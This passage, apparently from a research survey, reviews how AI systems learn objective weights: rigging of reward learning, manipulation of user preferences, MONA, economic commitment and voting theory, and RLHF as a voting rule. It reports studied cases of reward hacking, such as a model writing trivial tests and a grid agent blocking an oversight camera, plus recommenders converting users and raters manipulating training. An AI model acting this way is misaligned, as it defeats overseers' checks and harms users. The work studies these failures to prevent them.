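As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose learning from what would have happened without the agent's interference. They imagine telling an agent to maximize whatever reward function someone put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can't affect what was written then. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can insert a reward function of its own. But if it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, inserting one no longer helps, because that reveals nothing about what people would have written.

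To make any learning procedure uninfluenceable, the designer picks a default policy. For each possible world, the agent works out which reward function it would have learned by following that policy, and treats that function as correct.

Armstrong and colleagues tested it on a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father stands one square west and the mother two squares east. Reaching the money earns 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor's, and every move costs 0.1. Until the ordinary agent asks someone, its objective is an equal mixture of the two reward functions. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

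| What the agent believes | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banking, father says medicine | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say medicine | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, but on an unknown career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because its objective becomes fully the banker's only when it hears her say it. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second case, the ordinary agent avoids both parents and takes the money while its objective is still half banking, because asking either parent would make medicine its objective. When all four combinations are equally likely, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is closer, and he disagrees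 with the mother half the time.

The figures for that third case depend on whose answer counts as correct. If the father's answer counted as correct, the ordinary agent would earn 5.2 and the agent that follows the mother would earn 2.25. Choosing the default policy is therefore a value judgment, though it could easily be mistaken for a technical setting.

The remedy also removes some of the flexibility that makes learning attractive. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers have to define in advance what counts as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. The weights can still change as the agent learns more facts, but the rule that turns facts into weights is fixed in advance, just as preset weights are.

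### Bob and the conspiracy theories

People who use a recommender system or a chatbot every day may well come to want different things as a result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and which the system's actions can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can be used to evaluate any action, including actions taken while the person is in another state.

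Bob is not a conspiracy theorist, but he would become one if a system showed him conspiracy content. At each step the system either shows him this content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or leaves him alone, which returns him to his original state.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's rating | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's rating | −100 | 100 |

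Original Bob would never want the content, even if he were converted, whereas converted Bob would always want it. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, a situation Carroll and colleagues call *normatively ambiguous*.

Suppose the designers score each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, roughly as a recommender system does when it maximizes clicks over time. Showing him conspiracy content at all H steps earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1, or 100H − 200 in all. Leaving him alone earns 10H. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, so it converts him, as it does over any longer horizon.

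Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic settings with two reward functions, where a person who changes from one to the other can't change back. A system that scores each step by the person's preferences at that step will cause the change, given a long enough horizon, if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it.

Even if the ratings are right, they show that Bob is better off converted only if his ratings before and after conversion are on the same scale and it makes sense to add them up. Original Bob could have stated a stronger objection, but to prevent his conversion over 100 steps, his initial rating would have had to be below −8,900. If he may adjust his ratings to get his way, converted Bob may too, and neither has a reason to stop adjusting them.

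### Scoring by initial preferences

If the system scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, it no longer has an incentive to convert him, because those preferences always rate conspiracy content at −100. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it shows him conspiracy content forever and draws him back in if he loses interest on his own. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences at the first session poses a similar risk, since it may keep encouraging unhealthy habits of thought that the patient would later have questioned. Periodic retraining may not help, because a patient whose views the chatbot has preserved may state the same preferences again.

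Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant that maximizes his initial preferences urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps urging him on. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the numbers can make his later misery arbitrarily severe.

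How the system plans matters as much as how often it relearns. An assistant that relearned Bob's preferences at every step, but planned as if they would stay the same, would leave the original Bob alone because it wouldn't count the 100 per step that Bob would give once converted. If Bob had already been converted, it would keep him that way. It would urge Derek to become a poet and stop as soon as he disliked it.

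### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation counts. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, Derek and a news reader. Clickbait gives the reader more immediate satisfaction than ordinary news, but it causes disillusionment and lowers later ratings. Bob starts out unconverted. The last column assumes a horizon of at most two steps.

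| Notion | Preferences that count | Bob | Derek | News reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at each step | Converts him if the horizon exceeds two steps | Leaves him alone | Clickbait at the last step only |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converts him | Urges poetry until the last step | Ordinary news |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Urges poetry | Clickbait |
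| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Urges poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, but the system may not change how they evolve | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Urges poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
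| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Ordinary news |

Scoring by final preferences is even more permissive than real-time scoring. Under it, the system converts Bob with a planning horizon of just one step, because only the rating he gives afterward counts. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings, where people judge a response after reading it.

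ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The policy must also be on the Pareto front of the policies that pass this test, with each set of preferences counted as an objective. Converting Bob fails the first requirement because original Bob prefers to be left alone.

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three cases, but only by doing nothing or serving the ordinary news. In another example, about a man who drinks too little water, ParetoUD does recommend acting, by making him more anxious about dehydration so that he drinks more. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to judge.

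They also explain why a cleverer formula wouldn't solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The model does leave out whatever makes the cases different, but designers would have to identify that difference and add it to the model for every kind of influence a system might have.

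### Planning fewer steps ahead

Bob's conversion increases the system's reward only after the second step, so an obvious precaution is to shorten the horizon. Carroll and colleagues find that this rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for other influence to raise reward. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait because it doesn't account for the reader's later disillusionment, as a system with a longer horizon would. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

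Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to give an agent some foresight without long-horizon optimization. Their agent maximizes only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the overseer's current approval.

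In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which it had to run against its own tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. A model trained one step at a time with the same reward functions earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

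A second experiment shows how the horizon and the quality of the overseer's judgment interact. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the agent learns to block the camera with one box and then push both in. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, it does the task as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise there was still a horizon at which it did so without tampering with the camera.

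The drawback is that the agent learns only long-term plans whose value an overseer can see in advance. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, made a move in their second game that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that their method could produce such a move. In early 2025 they considered the method unnecessary for the AI systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

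Short horizons also don't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as telling people what they want to hear. If one flattering answer raises a user's rating, and that rating changes the weights, a system that never plans ahead can still shift the weights.

### Feedback the system can't affect

An overseer's approval can restore the incentive that a short horizon removes. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications and then decide on them without considering nationality, although using nationality would have raised its reward. When they replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with the result of passing it to a frozen copy of the model, nationality began to affect the decisions again. They conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer and never on how it turns out.

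This restriction is a major drawback because outcomes are often the best evidence that a weight is wrong. A city that gives safety too little weight may find out only from its accident figures. Forecasts can replace some of this evidence, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest prediction markets and even whole research projects as sources of approval. But forecasts can't reveal a harm that nobody foresaw.

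Natural shifts reward instead uses the preferences people would have had without the system. A company might estimate these from a random group of people who don't have access to it, provided that users don't influence the group. As a system spreads, such a group becomes harder to find, and it becomes harder to define what it would mean for the system to do nothing. A news feed, for instance, has to show its stories in some order. The approach also rules out deliberately helping people improve on the preferences they would otherwise have had, which is much of a tutor's or therapist's job.

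### Assistants that hold people back

A system can cause lock-in without planning. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models personal assistants that keep learning their users' values and act on what they have learned, which pulls users back toward their past values. At each step, the user's values move a fraction c of the way toward those that suit current conditions and a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's estimate of them. The estimate moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's actual values.

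If conditions change at a steady rate, the user's values eventually lag (α + λ)/(λc) steps behind. With the model's defaults of 0.1 for α and λ and 0.05 for c, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 1/c, or 20 steps, without an assistant. Raising α, the strength of the pull, to 0.5 increases the lag to 120 steps, while raising λ to 0.5 and leaving α at 0.1 reduces it to 24.

Users may not notice this. The gap between their values and the assistant's picture of them equals the change over 1/λ steps, which is 10 steps at the default setting, however strong the pull is. People in the model keep using an assistant as long as it matches them, so they may rely on it heavily while they and the assistant both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated sudden changes in conditions for 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. Recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1, and faster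 relearning largely removed the delay.

These results make a good case for frequent updating, but the model uses no data from real people and assumes that an assistant can only hold its user back. It also assumes that conditions determine which values are best and that people drift toward those values when left alone. That drift could be bad for Bob if everyone around him were a conspiracy theorist. The model also leaves out assistants that choose their actions to change people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for models that learn each user's preferences, but concedes that such models might gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions.

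### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing and that a system people use regularly can't avoid influencing them. They instead propose maximizing an estimate of the person's well-being while limiting how the system may change the person. One limit is on conflict among the person's short-term wants, practical goals, sense of identity and values. Another is on how dissatisfied the person would be when looking back from the preferences they end up with.

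The limit on later dissatisfaction doesn't protect Bob, because once converted, he approves of what happened. Protecting him would require limiting how much his preferences or beliefs change, which Kanwal and Tran also propose. A limit on preference change alone would treat Diana and Bob alike. But Kanwal and Tran's model tracks beliefs separately from preferences, so in principle it could allow the nudge that gets Diana to exercise and forbid content that leaves Bob with false beliefs. Someone would then have to decide which beliefs are false and how much change to allow before the system starts to influence the people it learns from.

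## Economic theory on commitment, strategic behavior and combining preferences

People also adapt to the systems that serve them. Someone who knows how a government, an employer or a program weighs its goals can act before it decides, or can misreport what they want. Economists developed much of the theory of both responses long before developers began training chatbots on human ratings.

### Fixed weights without commitment

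Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain. But once houses are there, it is worth the expense to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. If the government could bind itself never to protect the houses, nobody would build and it would pay nothing.

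Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on a fixed objective, with weights that never change, and that officials know what effects their actions will have. Even so, choosing the best action at each moment gives a worse result than following a suitable rule set in advance, a problem known as *time inconsistency*. Fixed weights therefore don't commit officials to a course of action, because they may still be free to choose each action afresh.

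Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, apply the argument to inflation. Their central bank dislikes inflation but wants more employment than the economy normally provides, because taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment too low. Inflation helps only when it takes people by surprise. A simple version, with output in place of employment, has two equations:

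- Output: y = y* + π − πᵉ
- Loss: λ(y − y* − k)² + π²

Here y* is the normal level of output, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect. The bank wants output to be k above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation.

If the bank takes expectations as given, its loss is smallest when π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). Let λ be 0.5 and k be 2. When people expect zero inflation, the bank chooses 0.67. But people understand the bank's incentives, so they won't keep expecting zero. If they expect 0.67, the bank chooses 0.89. Expectations match the bank's choice only when both equal λk, which is 1. Inflation then surprises nobody, so output is back at y*, and the loss is 0.5 × 2² + 1² = 3. A bank bound by law to zero inflation gets the same output with a loss of 2.

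The bank's loss is lowest, at 1.33, if people believe in the rule and the bank then breaks it. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, ask whether concern for its reputation could stop the bank from doing this. In their model, people who have been fooled expect high inflation for one period and then trust the bank again. The loss from this punishment equals the gain from cheating, but it comes a period later and so counts for less. The bank therefore can't sustain zero inflation, but it can sustain a rule that allows some inflation. By their formulas, if next period's losses count 90 percent as much as today's, the lowest sustainable inflation is about 5 percent of what an unconstrained bank would produce. If they count half as much, the lowest sustainable inflation is a third of that level.

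### Delegating to someone with different weights

Another solution is to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. In the example above, average inflation is wk if the banker's weight on output is w, so the best banker has a weight of zero. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, shows that a weight of zero is too extreme when shocks hit the economy, because a banker who ignores output does nothing to cushion them.

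The table shows the size of the effect when output is also subject to a shock, equally likely to be positive or negative, that the bank observes after people have formed their expectations. It gives the public's average loss, still calculated with the public's own weight of 0.5.

| Banker's weight on output | Shocks of ±2 | Shocks of ±3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (inflation is always zero) | 4.00 | 6.50 |
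| 0.19 | 3.66 | 5.55 |
| 0.26 | 3.70 | 5.49 |
| 0.5 (same as the public) | 4.33 | 6.00 |

The best weight is about 0.19 for the smaller shocks and 0.26 for the larger ones. With the larger shocks, even an unconstrained bank that shares the public's weight does better than one that never allows inflation. Rogoff concludes more generally that the ideal banker puts "a large, but finite, weight on inflation".

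A system that learned the public's weight perfectly would undo this arrangement. If its weight started at 0.19 and rose to 0.5 as the system gathered opinions, the loss in the calmer economy would rise from 3.66 to 4.33. A gap between the weights in use and people's own weights is therefore not always drift, since people may have good reason to endorse a banker who doesn't share their priorities.

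A rule that kept average inflation at zero but still responded to shocks would do better than any banker in the table, with losses of 3.33 and 5.00. However, legislators would have to describe every relevant shock in advance, which is difficult for the same reason as writing a complete contract. In practice, central banks use judgment. According to Dupraz (2026), they typically prioritize output when a supply shock looks temporary and put more weight on inflation when the shock looks persistent, because they fear that people will come to expect higher inflation. Lacking commitment may also do substantial harm. Rogoff (2023), in *Monetary Policy Without Commitment*, finds a large welfare loss relative to inflation targeting in a modern model where firms change their prices only slowly.

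### Updating while people respond

Kydland and Prescott also simulated a government that keeps revising its policy as new data come in. The government varies a tax credit for business investment to steady the economy. Economists estimate how firms invest, and officials choose the best policy given that estimate. Firms then change their behavior because they anticipate the new policy, so the economists revise their estimate and the cycle repeats.

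In one run, the first two rounds of revision steadied the economy. Performance then got worse, and the process settled on a policy that was clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. In another run, the process never settled, and the economy's swings grew with each round. Whenever the process did settle, Kydland and Prescott found a simple fixed rule that did better, usually by a lot.

The government's weights stayed the same, and only its understanding of firms' behavior changed. But a system that learns its weights from people who anticipate the next update could enter a similar cycle. Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and suggest that new rules might take effect only after two years. This favors scheduled revision over continuous updating.

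The argument applies to an AI system only if people foresee its choices and act first. Content producers who adapt to a platform's ranking weights do this, while someone asking a chatbot a single question mostly doesn't. A customer-service agent could easily create the same problem as in the flood plain example. If its objective gives weight to keeping customers, it will give refunds to those who threaten to leave, and customers will learn to make threats. A company can hold software to a no-refund rule more reliably than a legislature can hold an official to a policy, but the company can also change the software tomorrow, so customers have to trust it not to.

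### Strong incentives and unmeasured work

A rule can misdirect effort even when everyone expects it and nobody breaks it, as when teachers paid by test scores neglect creative thinking. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) work out how large a bonus tied to such a measure should be.

In their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate α times a measured result, so α is the weight on that result. Suppose a unit of effort on tested skills is worth b₁ to the school and a unit on creative thinking is worth b₂. Because teaching is tiring, each unit of effort that the bonus adds to tested skills takes half a unit away from creative thinking. If the tests measure effort exactly, the best bonus rate is

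α = b₁ − b₂/2.

When effort on tested skills and effort on creative thinking are each worth 1, the best bonus rate on test scores is 0.5, half of what tested skills are worth. If creative thinking is worth 2, the best rate is zero, and if it is worth 3, the school should penalize high scores. But if work on tested skills makes creative teaching easier, so that each extra unit of the first adds half a unit of the second, the best rate becomes b₁ + b₂/2, where b₁ is the value of tested skills and b₂ is the value of creative thinking. The bonus should then exceed the value of tested skills. In either case, noise in the test scores lowers the best rate, because teachers who dislike risk want compensation for uncertain pay.

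Holmström and Milgrom find a starker result for home remodeling, where an owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for speed would draw all the builder's effort to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. They think this explains why bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality.

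Like the teacher on a fixed salary, the builder must be willing to do some careful work without a bonus. A program that only maximizes its reward has no such tendency, but language-model training often penalizes a model for moving away from its original behavior, which can have a similar effect. If the reward for the measured qualities is weak relative to this penalty, the model keeps more of its original good behavior.

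The allowance for risk doesn't apply to a program, which needs no compensation for uncertain pay. Holmström and Milgrom also propose giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks to another. This remedy seems to carry over, since a company could train separate models for the two kinds of work. Learning the weights from ratings wouldn't remove the problem, because people can rate only the qualities they notice.

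### Averages, medians and exaggeration

People whose reports determine the weights may be able to gain by lying. Suppose five voters decide what share of a budget a program should get. Four want 20 percent and one wants 36 percent. If the share is set to the average of their reports and everyone is honest, the program gets 23.2 percent. But the fifth voter can report 100 percent, which raises the average to (4 × 20 + 100)/5 = 36 percent, the share that voter wants.

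The other four can retaliate by reporting zero. The average of four zeros and 100 is 20, and nobody can then gain by changing their report. The four get the share they want, but a program that learned from these reports would conclude that the town is split between 0 and 100 percent, when everyone wants a share between 20 and 36.

If the median decides, the program gets 20 percent whatever the fifth voter reports. More generally, a voter who wants more than the median can change it only by reporting a share below the median, which moves the result further from what they want. Economists call a rule *strategy-proof* if no voter can gain by misreporting. The median is strategy-proof when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each voter has a favorite share and is less satisfied the further the result is from it in either direction.

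Not all preferences are single-peaked. On a committee of three, two voters might want 0 and 30 percent, while the third wants 60 but thinks a half-funded program is worse than none. If the third voter reports honestly, the median is 30. Reporting zero instead moves the median to zero and cancels the program, which that voter prefers. The town in the road example would have the same problem if some residents would accept either the fast road or the quiet one but hate the compromise.

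Even when everyone is honest, choosing the median can leave voters more dissatisfied overall than choosing the average. If each voter's dissatisfaction equals the square of the distance from their favorite share, the total is 204.8 at the average and 256 at the median. At the 36 percent that the fifth voter can obtain by lying, it is 1,024. Here the median adds little dissatisfaction compared with what it prevents if one voter lies, but it would add more if a large minority wanted a much bigger program.

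Someone also has to choose which median to use. In *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) build on the economist Hervé Moulin's description of strategy-proof rules in terms of *phantom voters*, fixed ballots that the designer adds before taking the median. In the budget example, the median of the nine ballots is 36 percent if the four phantoms are set at 100 percent, and 20 percent if they are set at zero. Both rules are strategy-proof, so a designer who is required to use a strategy-proof rule still has a good deal of room to favor large or small programs.

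Jennings and colleagues extend their results to several dimensions when people's preferences on each are separable from the rest. Budget shares and trade-off weights are harder because they must add up to a fixed total. For example, three voters might want to divide a budget among three programs as (45, 45, 10), (70, 0, 30) and (0, 70, 30). The medians of 45, 45 and 30 add up to 120, so officials scale them down to 37.5, 37.5 and 25. If the first voter reports (50, 50, 0) instead, the scaled result is about (38.5, 38.5, 23.1), which is closer to what that voter wants on all three programs. Participatory budgets and AI systems with several objectives can both face this problem.

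### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) studied voting rules that always pick exactly one winner, allow at least three options to win, and let voters rank the options in any order. They proved that any such rule is open to strategic voting unless it is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favorite among the options that can win always wins.

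The theorem doesn't apply when only two options can win. A town choosing between road A and road C can hold a majority vote in which nobody gains by voting for the road they like less. Averaging everyone's preferred weight on speed is less safe, because a resident who wants road A would report a weight of 1. The theorem also doesn't cover single-peaked preferences, since it assumes that voters may have any ranking. It doesn't cover lotteries, such as drawing a resident at random and building that person's favorite road, or rules that pay people for their reports.

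Where it applies, the theorem proves only that some voter could gain in some situation. Whether people will find and use such opportunities depends on what they know about the rule and about each other. The danger may be small with anonymous raters who are paid to compare a few chatbot answers. An organized group that wants a chatbot to favor its cause has better information and more reason to use it.

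### The voting rule inside preference learning

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers rather than state trade-off weights. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), raters choose between pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. The standard formula assigns a score u(a) to each answer a and predicts that a beats b with probability exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))). It assigns each answer a single score even if the raters disagree.

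In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the scores a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons rank answers by *Borda count*, an old voting rule based on the average share of comparisons an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

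For example, raters might compare three answers to a medical question: a direct answer, an answer with warnings, and a refusal. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank them in that order, while the other 40 percent like the answer with warnings best and the direct answer least.

| | Against direct | Against warnings | Against refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
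| Answer with warnings | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The answer with warnings gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the direct answer. If the engineers leave refusals out of the comparisons, the direct answer wins by 60 to 40. By choosing which answers to show, the engineers therefore settle a trade-off between directness and caution, probably without anyone noticing.

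Raters can also exploit the rule. If more than 20 percent of all raters prefer the direct answer but pretend to like refusals better than warnings, the Borda count of the answer with warnings drops below 60 percent and the direct answer wins.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20 percent gain 10. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the chatbot should mention them, but 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit, however much data it has. Recovery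 is possible if the differences among raters behave like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. They also warn that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous, since a few people may hold extreme ones.

The result covers disagreements between objectives as well as between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52 percent of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4 percent, and the combined one 25 percent. No designer chose the 25 percent rate; it resulted from mixing the two sets of comparisons.

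As a remedy, they trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful preferences to 13 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. This method catches answers that look good by one standard and bad by another. Choosing how far down the range to look again means setting a weight on caution, but designers can see and discuss this weight.

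Designers can also choose another voting rule. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model toward answers that no alternative beats in head-to-head comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) relates this family of methods to *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule from the 1980s. In the medical example, this rule picks the direct answer whether or not refusals are included, because the direct answer beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But it gives 40 percent of the raters the answer they like least. Some people will reasonably prefer the Borda count's compromise, so designers should choose the rule deliberately.

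### Strategy-proof learning from feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model. In its example, two raters judge answers on two features, which might be brevity and accuracy. One rater values only brevity and the other only accuracy. Answer a scores 0.5 on both, and answer b scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on accuracy. If both raters report honestly, a has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as they like brevity, the reported total for a falls to 0.5 and b wins. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

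They prove that a single strategic rater can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k raters, any strategy-proof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Suppose each of ten raters has a favorite answer worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. A method that always follows one rater is strategy-proof, but it picks that rater's favorite, which gives an average benefit of 0.1 instead of the compromise's 0.99.

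Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. A rater's maximum gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. Adding raters brings the median closer to the average, but another error term grows in proportion to their number. Doubling the number of raters while keeping that term constant requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

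The guarantee requires that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. In the town example, if speed and quiet can each range from 2 to 9, some road would have to score 9 on both. Everyone who likes speed and quiet would choose that road without having to weigh one against the other. With enough data, the method then only has to determine whether to raise or lower each feature. This helps when raters disagree about direction, such as whether answers should be longer or shorter, but it does little for the central problem of trade-off weights, where people want more of two things and can't have both.

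*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one way raters can manipulate training. How often raters choose an option indicates how much they care about it, so they can exaggerate a preference by choosing that option more often. A rater with a mild preference for short answers might choose them 60 percent of the time, but could exaggerate by choosing them every time. In the paper's model, if all raters always choose the option they prefer, training approaches a strategy-proof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. This result depends on splitting the decision into separate issues, since raters who compare whole answers can still manipulate a Borda count by reversing some of their choices.

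*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people for truthful opinions even when nobody can check the answer. But Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications, and a company that learns from millions of unpaid users can hardly rely on them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) instead uses differences in quality between models to judge how reliable each user's choices are, and filters or weights the data accordingly. This should help with careless users, but it could also discount honest people with unusual tastes. Taking the median for each feature is vulnerable online because one person with many accounts gets many votes.

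Voting theory also takes voters' preferences as given before the vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a deployed system changes the inputs and feedback it receives later. Taking the median of votes may stop a voter from exaggerating, but a recommender could still turn most of its users into conspiracy theorists and then count their sincere votes.

It isn't clear that raters should count as voters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extension, evidence and authority. If raters extend the designers' judgment, as employees applying written instructions do, the company has already chosen the trade-off and needs to catch raters' mistakes. If their answers are evidence, for instance about whether medical advice is accurate, one specialist may deserve more weight than a hundred laypeople. The case for giving each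 rater an equal vote is strongest when raters have the authority to decide. A company that claims this authority for its raters also has to explain why those particular people should have it.

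## Simulations that recover a user's weights from feedback

A system that learns weights in use must be able to act on each new estimate without retraining from scratch. Computer scientists usually first train an agent that can follow any weights it receives, then search for the weights that suit a particular user. The search changes only a few numbers, so it needs much less feedback than training does.

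### One policy for every weight

A *weight-conditioned policy* takes the weights as an input, along with what the agent observes. A delivery robot with such a policy would take a fast, noisy route when the weight on speed is 0.9 and a slow, quiet one when it is 0.1. The training program keeps drawing new weights, so a single neural network trains on many trade-offs. The network that Abels and colleagues trained on changing ore prices works this way.

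In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) made the training more efficient and added a way to find weights that nobody states. Suppose the robot's routes have the same values as the town's three roads. Training with a speed weight of 0.6 has so far produced only a clumsy route worth (5, 5), for a total of 5. Training with a weight of 0.9 has produced the (9, 2) route, which would total 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 at a weight of 0.6. Earlier methods update the estimate for 0.6 using only the network's predictions for that weight. The new method also checks its predictions for other weights, so it can use the better route immediately.

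In symbols, the new target for the value of an action is

r + γQ(s′, a′, w′).

Here r lists the rewards from the current step, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and Q is the network's list of expected future rewards. The method picks the action a′ and the weights w′ that maximize the weighted total w · Q(s′, a′, w′), where w is the weight vector in use. Earlier methods keep w′ equal to w. Yang and colleagues prove that each full round of updates shrinks the largest error in the weighted totals to at most γ times its previous size, so the estimates converge on the best total for every weight vector. In practice they update on small samples of experiences and weights, which the proof doesn't cover. Because the totals are weighted sums, the agent still can't find a compromise in a concave part of the Pareto front.

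One test simulated a restaurant-booking service where users differ in how much they value a successful booking relative to a short conversation. The agent succeeded more often as the weight on success rose. Agents trained on one fixed reward behaved the same for everyone, and they did worse for users who put more than half the weight on success.

### Hidden weights behind a score

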